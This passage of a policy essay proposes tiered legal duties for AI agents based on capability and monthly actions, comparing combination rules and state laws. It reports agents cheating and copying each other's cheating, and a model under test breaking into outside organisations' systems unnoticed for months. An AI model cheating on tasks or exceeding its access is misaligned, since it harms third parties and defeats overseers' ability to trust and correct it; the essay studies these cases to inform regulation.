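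Defences can spread among agents too. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they could see one cheater and nobody had objected. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents still cheated after reading one.

Learning from failures depends on someone noticing them. The break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. A new model may bring new faults, so the learning partly starts again with each release. If the first failure is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late to prevent the harm.

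### Dangerous models with few users

Developers also keep some models away from the public because they are dangerous. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes another model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company planned to use only internally. The models with the fewest users might therefore be among the most hazardous. Opening Mythos to everyone would still almost certainly increase the risk from it, so this pattern would not show that wide use makes models safe.

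Like the tonnage of a chemical, the volume of an agent's use is a better guide to how that agent's risk changes than to how its risk compares with another agent's. A regulator can expect more ordinary mistakes as the same agent is used more, but cannot assume that a little-used model needs little attention. If no duties applied below some number of users, a developer's most dangerous model might be exempt because few people use it.

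Restricting access to a model can also leave some exposure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a software flaw to access Anthropic's models for purposes outside their work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody stole the model itself, but a theft would have made the real exposure impossible to measure without changing the official user count.

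### Sorting harms by how well volume predicts them

Most of these cases fit Röttger and colleagues' view that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Deployment volume is a better guide to the risk of small, frequent harms than to the risk of rare, severe ones.

| Harm | How it changes with use | Does deployment volume predict it? | What else a regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
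| Separate mistakes, such as deleting the wrong account | Straight line | Well, once the failure rate is known | Failures per million runs |
| False tips and other errors that people have to sort out | Slow at first, then steep once staff cannot keep up | Partly | How many errors staff can handle |
| Dangerous instructions that someone needs only once | Steep at first, then level | Partly, until the first success | The chance of success per attempt |
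| Faults that the developer can find and fix | Rises until the fix, then levels off | Partly | The share of failures noticed and the time to fix them |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Can rise faster than use until most agents cheat | Partly | How many agents see each other's work |
| Break-ins by a model under test | Unrelated to public use | Not at all | What the model can do and which systems it can reach |
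| Theft or unauthorised use of a restricted model | Can jump while the official count stays the same | Not at all | How well the developer protects the model |

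## Agent obligations scaled to both factors: a worked scheme

Since deployment volume is a poor guide to severe harms, a law on AI agents would have to combine it with capability. The illustrative scheme below makes it easier to compare ways of combining the two. Its thresholds and three agents are invented.

### Tiers, bands and duties

Testers place each agent in one of three tiers, according to the worst it could do with the tools and permissions it has:

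- limited: mistakes that cost people time or small sums of money
- substantial: serious harm to a person or business, such as emptying an account or changing a prescription
- severe: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The figures for the severe tier come from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

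The scheme also counts actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent, such as sending a message or making a payment. Each tier and each monthly band has a number of duties, which are cumulative, like the annexes of REACH.

| Number of duties | Duty added | Capability tier that calls for this number | Actions a month that call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Under 1 million |
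| 1 | Register | Limited | 1 to 10 million |
| 2 | Report incidents | Substantial | 10 to 100 million |
| 3 | Run full tests | None | 100 million to 1 billion |
| 4 | Admit outside evaluators | Severe | 1 billion or more |

To register, a company sends the authority the result of a short screening test, which sets the tier, and a list of what the agent can do and whom it can affect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider's basic task under EU law is already to inventory an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Full tests measure how often the agent goes wrong, and the company repeats them for each new configuration.

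Reporting comes before testing because it is cheaper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company bears the cost of a report only when something has gone wrong.

### Three agents

| Agent | Who uses it | Actions a month | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that orders groceries and sends short messages | 20 million people | 200 million | Limited |
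| Cyber agent that can break into well-defended networks | 40 vetted firms, to find holes in their own systems | 200,000 | Severe |
| Business agent that handles invoices, refunds and customer records | 3,000 companies | 500 million | Substantial |

Suppose each agent gets one action in a million wrong. The assistant then makes 200 mistakes a month, mostly duplicate orders and messages to the wrong person. Its maker should register the assistant and report any pattern of incidents, but fully testing every new version would be expensive and would prevent little harm.

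The business agent makes 500 mistakes a month, including wrong payments and lost records, so full tests seem worthwhile. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million actions without a mistake. That is a lot for a laboratory, but customers' agents perform that many in under five hours. The authority could accept records of real use as part of the evidence, provided that someone checks them for mistakes.

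The cyber agent seems to need all four duties. It goes wrong about once every five months, but a single mistake could mean breaking into a company that never agreed to a test, as happened during Anthropic's evaluations. A thief or a dishonest employee could also cause such a break-in deliberately.

### Four ways to combine the factors

Each rule turns the two numbers in the duties table into one:

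- both factors required: take the lower number
- either factor sufficient: take the higher number
- combined score: add the numbers, halve the total and round up
- bands with an override: take the number for the band, less one for an agent in the limited tier, but impose all four duties on a severe agent at any volume.

| Agent | Duties it seems to need | Both required | Either sufficient | Combined score | Bands with override |
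|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyber agent | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Business agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring both factors overburdens nobody, but it misses the cyber agent completely and exempts the business agent from its tests. The rule treats exposure below the lowest threshold as zero. The principle that risk needs both hazard and exposure doesn't justify this, because an agent that can break into networks still creates exposure when it takes 200,000 actions.

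If either factor alone is enough to trigger the duties, the cyber agent and the business agent get the duties they need. But the assistant's maker has to run full tests on a product that mainly orders groceries, and repeat them whenever it changes the underlying model. This rule has some merit if the screening test is poor, because an agent that millions of people use would get full tests even when the screening had found nothing. US regulators can similarly require tests of a widely used chemical without evidence of harm.

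The combined score suits the assistant and the business agent but gives the cyber agent the same two duties as the assistant. A regulator could try to fix this by raising the severe tier's number from four to at least seven, since (7 + 0) ÷ 2 rounds up to four and (6 + 0) ÷ 2 is only three. A severe agent would then owe every duty even if nobody used it, which is the same result as an override that ignores exposure for severe agents.

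A score can also be mistaken for a measurement of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and recommends capabilities as a useful metric for that reason. Rough weights are acceptable for ECHA because it uses its score only to set priorities, but in a scheme for agents, one point could decide whether an agent's maker has a legal duty.

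Bands with an override produce the right result for all three agents, but the rule was designed with agents like these in mind. It works less well for a hypothetical fourth agent, used by 30 hospitals, that updates prescriptions and performs 600,000 actions a month. This agent belongs in the substantial tier but falls below the lowest band, so the rule imposes no duties, even though one error in a million actions would mean about seven wrong prescriptions a year. The either-factor rule would at least require registration and incident reports.

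A scheme based on volume should supplement rules about particular uses rather than replace them, because the number of actions an agent takes doesn't indicate whether they are prescriptions or refunds. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position in the EU depends on the field it works in, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act at any volume. One that answers customers and processes refunds mainly has to disclose that it is an AI, unless it becomes part of decisions about credit or insurance.

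The override also applies regardless of who gets the agent, so the cyber agent would carry the same four duties even if its maker sold it to anyone with a credit card. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds the same gap in developers' own safety policies and in laws based on training compute. Both set out what developers must do as capability rises but include little on who may obtain that capability. Outside evaluators could check how the maker vets its customers, but a law would probably need separate rules on access for the most dangerous agents.

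### A minimum duty below the lowest band

The override can miss agents that fall below the registration threshold. The cyber agent performs fewer than a million actions a month, so its maker does not have to register it. Without registration there is no screening test, so nobody finds out that the agent belongs in the severe tier.

The scheme therefore needs a small duty that starts with a company's first customer. The company would screen its agent, file the result with a monthly count of the agent's actions, and report serious incidents. Most companies could cite the model developer's screening if it covered the tools they use. Someone who builds an agent for personal use would have no obligations.

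Incident reports cost companies little but cost the authority more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running a mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents and reviewing the reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be much larger. They also warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. They advise starting with a narrow list of harms, making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and widening the list as reports come in.

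But the list can be too narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only at catastrophic scale, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developers. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests did limited damage and probably would not qualify. The list should include any case in which an agent enters a stranger's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage, because a later break-in might cause harm.

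Nobody can file a count for open models that people run on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A developer cannot withdraw such a model once it is public, so the screening has to happen before publication. It has to include the tools that people are likely to give the model, and any obligations triggered by a severe result have to apply before the model is published.

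A developer's use of its own agents is easier to cover. Ansari cites work by Pistillo, who finds that the EU AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems used inside a company, but adds that nobody has worked out what this requires in practice. The scheme would count agents' actions inside the company like any others.

### Counting across providers, and splitting to stay under a limit

Suppose 60 companies build booking agents on the same model, and each agent performs 900,000 actions a month. None of the companies reaches the lowest band, but together their agents perform 54 million actions a month. If the model misreads a common type of calendar, all 60 agents make the same mistake. REACH has the same problem when twelve companies import the same paint additive and each stays below the lowest tonnage band.

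Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law already makes the model's developer responsible for the model and the agent's builder responsible for the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary between the two leads to misplaced duties, duplicated work and gaps in enforcement. It suggests asking whether each part has its own responsible actor who controls it.

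The scheme would count the booking agents' actions twice, once to set the developer's duties and once to set each booking company's. The model's developer owes the duties for all 54 million actions, because only the developer can fix the model. Each booking company owes the duties for its own agent's 900,000 actions, because it decides what that agent may do. The authority would get the total by adding up the companies' reports, as Röttger and colleagues propose for user counts.

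The business agent's maker could also escape the full tests by dividing its 500 million actions among six subsidiaries, each with about 83 million. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act prevent companies from splitting revenue this way by adding together the revenue of all companies under common control, and the scheme could do the same with actions.

Other splits are harder to stop. The supplier could sell the agent as software that customers run themselves, so that each of the 3,000 companies counts only about 167,000 actions. The scheme should attribute those actions to the supplier, which would have to collect the figures from customers or estimate them from licences. A supplier could also offer several versions that differ only in name, so versions with the same permissions should count as one agent.

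Smaller models that a developer derives from a larger one raise a similar problem. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest that the answer depends on the duty. One filing can cover a group of similar models if the duty mostly produces paperwork, but a duty meant to prevent a particular harm may have to cover each derived model, or developers will evade it.

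Splitting does not help the cyber agent's maker, because volume makes no difference in the severe tier. The maker has a reason to get a low screening result instead. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many decided that it did not. The authority should therefore be able to repeat screening tests, at least on a random sample of agents.

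### Notice before an agent changes band

Full tests take time, and use can grow quickly in the meantime. Suppose the tests take three months. To have them finished when an agent reaches a limit, its maker has to start at

limit ÷ (1 + monthly growth)^3.

For the limit of 100 million actions, that is about 46 million if use grows by 30% a month and 12.5 million if it doubles every month. Few companies can predict their growth that well. A simpler rule would treat entry into one band as notice to prepare for the next. Each band's upper limit is ten times its lower limit, so even an agent whose use doubles monthly would take more than three months to cross one.

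That rule fails when a company releases an agent to all users of an existing product in one day. The company would have to forecast the agent's first-year use before launch and prepare for the band the forecast falls in. To keep duties from repeatedly starting and stopping, an agent could move down a band only after its use had stayed below the limit for several months.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test capability only once the model exists and measure use only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call this the problem of determination time. A law cannot sensibly make a duty about training data depend on a number that nobody knows until the product is on sale.

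For the severe tier, the company knows enough to act before release. It should meet all four duties before the first customer gets access, since one incident may do most of the damage. A limited agent can start work while its maker completes the paperwork. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a modest form of advance notice. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, though the statement covers little more than ownership, addresses and contact details.

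### Thresholds that age

REACH's tonnage thresholds have stayed the same since 2006, but thresholds for agents would become outdated much faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who spends the same amount every year can buy 13 times as many actions as the year before, an increase of more than one band.

| Agent, with constant spending | Actions a month now | After one year |
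|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 200 million | 2.6 billion |
| Cyber agent | 200,000 | 2.6 million |
| Business agent | 500 million | 6.5 billion |

The assistant and the business agent would both be in the top band within a year. Real growth could be slower, since customers may spend the savings on better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also cites earlier estimates of how fast prices are falling that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

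The limits should rise only if agents become more reliable. Lower prices alone don't justify raising them, because a cheap action can do as much harm as an expensive one. If the assistant performs 13 times as many actions and one in a million still goes wrong, its 200 mistakes a month become 2,600. The scheme could account for reliability by defining the bands by expected failures, so that the limit of 1 million actions becomes one expected failure a month. An agent that fails once in 13 million actions could then perform 13 million a month before it reached the lowest band. Companies would gain by making their agents more reliable, but the authority would need failure rates it could trust, which are expensive to establish.

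As agents become cheaper to use, volume also becomes a weaker guide to a company's ability to pay. The legislators who wrote REACH could assume that a company selling 1,000 tonnes had money for studies. A company whose agents perform 100 million actions might soon have only a few employees and little revenue. Such a company should still have to run the tests, but its limited means are a reason to share or subsidise the cost.

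Capability thresholds also go out of date. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The EU AI Act defines its top tier by comparison with the best models, which keeps the tier small but drops older models that are still as dangerous as before. The scheme uses a fixed level of harm instead, so its top tier keeps growing. The fixed level is better for severe harms, because an agent that can break into a hospital's computer systems does not become safer when a more capable one is released. The authority might later relax the duties if hospitals' defences improve.

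Training-compute thresholds have become outdated fastest. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had used 10^26 operations in training when the US government adopted that threshold in 2023. The first to exceed it came out in February 2025, and Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concludes that the EU's threshold would have to move with the frontier to match the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

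Someone therefore has to revise the numbers. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and expect that a law without it would soon cover the wrong models. Companies fear surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and agencies may lack the expertise. To address these concerns, Arnold and Bernardo propose fixed review dates, a clause stating which models the law is meant to reach, and a named body with enough staff. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, which is quicker and better suited to a 13-fold yearly change.

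### What California and New York use now

Both states use training compute as a rough measure of capability and revenue as a rough measure of deployment, since developers earn more when customers use their models more. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish basic information about each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days. Those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. New York adopted the same revenue test in an amendment that also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. These measures can miss a heavily used agent. If the business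 agent's 3,000 customers each pay $1,000 a month, its maker earns $36 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold. The maker probably never trained a frontier model either, so neither law would apply to it, even if its agent caused harm in the course of 500 million actions. The cyber agent's maker would avoid the heavier duties unless it or its affiliates had other large sources of income.

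### The case for simpler triggers

A company can work out in an afternoon whether SB 53 applies to it. Under the scheme, it would need a screening test, a definition of an action, figures from its customers and a growth forecast. Bommasani and colleagues judge a threshold by when a company can know the figure, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The states' two triggers meet these criteria better than the scheme's two.

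| Trigger | When the company knows | Ease of measurement | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly well-established methods | Partly, through whoever runs the data centre |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Easy | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Capability tests | After training | No agreed method yet | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Monthly actions | After release | Needs a common definition | Partly, from billing and system records |

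Arnold and Bernardo add four more criteria: how closely a trigger tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how long it will last. They think a compute trigger is clear and hard to evade, and that compute still correlates strongly with advanced capability. Companies usually know which side of the threshold they are on, because models differ in compute by factors of ten.

One could also argue for lighter obligations while so little is known. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Half of the scheme fits that view, since registration and incident reports are forms of transparency. They would also supply the figures regulators need to base the bands on more than guesses.

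The main reply is that a trigger can be easy to measure and still pick out the wrong agents. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use training compute alone, because it does not reflect how companies distribute a model or how people use it. They say that if regulators do use it, they should treat it as a simple first filter for deciding who needs closer examination. Arnold and Bernardo, who are more favourable to using compute, also recommend pairing it with tests of capability. In the scheme, compute could determine whether a model gets a long or a short screening test.

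The other common objection is that small developers could not manage the burden. PYMNTS reports that IBM and Meta opposed the New York bill for this reason. Assemblyman Alex Bores answered that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. That answer worked for a law about training but would not work for one about agents, because a company can run a very large number of agents without training any models.

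Suppose full tests cost $200,000 for each configuration and a company changes its model four times a year. The $800,000 total is about 2% of the business agent maker's $36 million revenue, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that has the same volume of actions and earns $2 million.

The California report advises against general thresholds based on a developer's size, though it accepts exemptions for small companies where the aim is to protect start-ups. Small teams can build influential and risky models, and the report gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A headcount rule would also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

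It would be better to reduce the cost of each duty. Small companies could reuse the model developer's tests, submit records of real use and retest only what a new model changes. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest releasing a model from some duties if it has caused no relevant harm after months of use. That makes sense for the assistant, but it would be a mistake for the cyber agent because its first serious incident could be catastrophic.

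Maldonado would keep the two factors separate. In her view, frontier laws should cover only models with exceptional capabilities, and other laws should deal with harms that depend on how people use AI. Bands with an override already come close to this. The override regulates dangerous capability, the bands regulate heavy use, and only the one-duty discount for limited agents combines the two. A legislature could drop the discount and pass two separate laws. The assistant's maker would then have to run full tests, but each law would be easier to write, update and defend in court.
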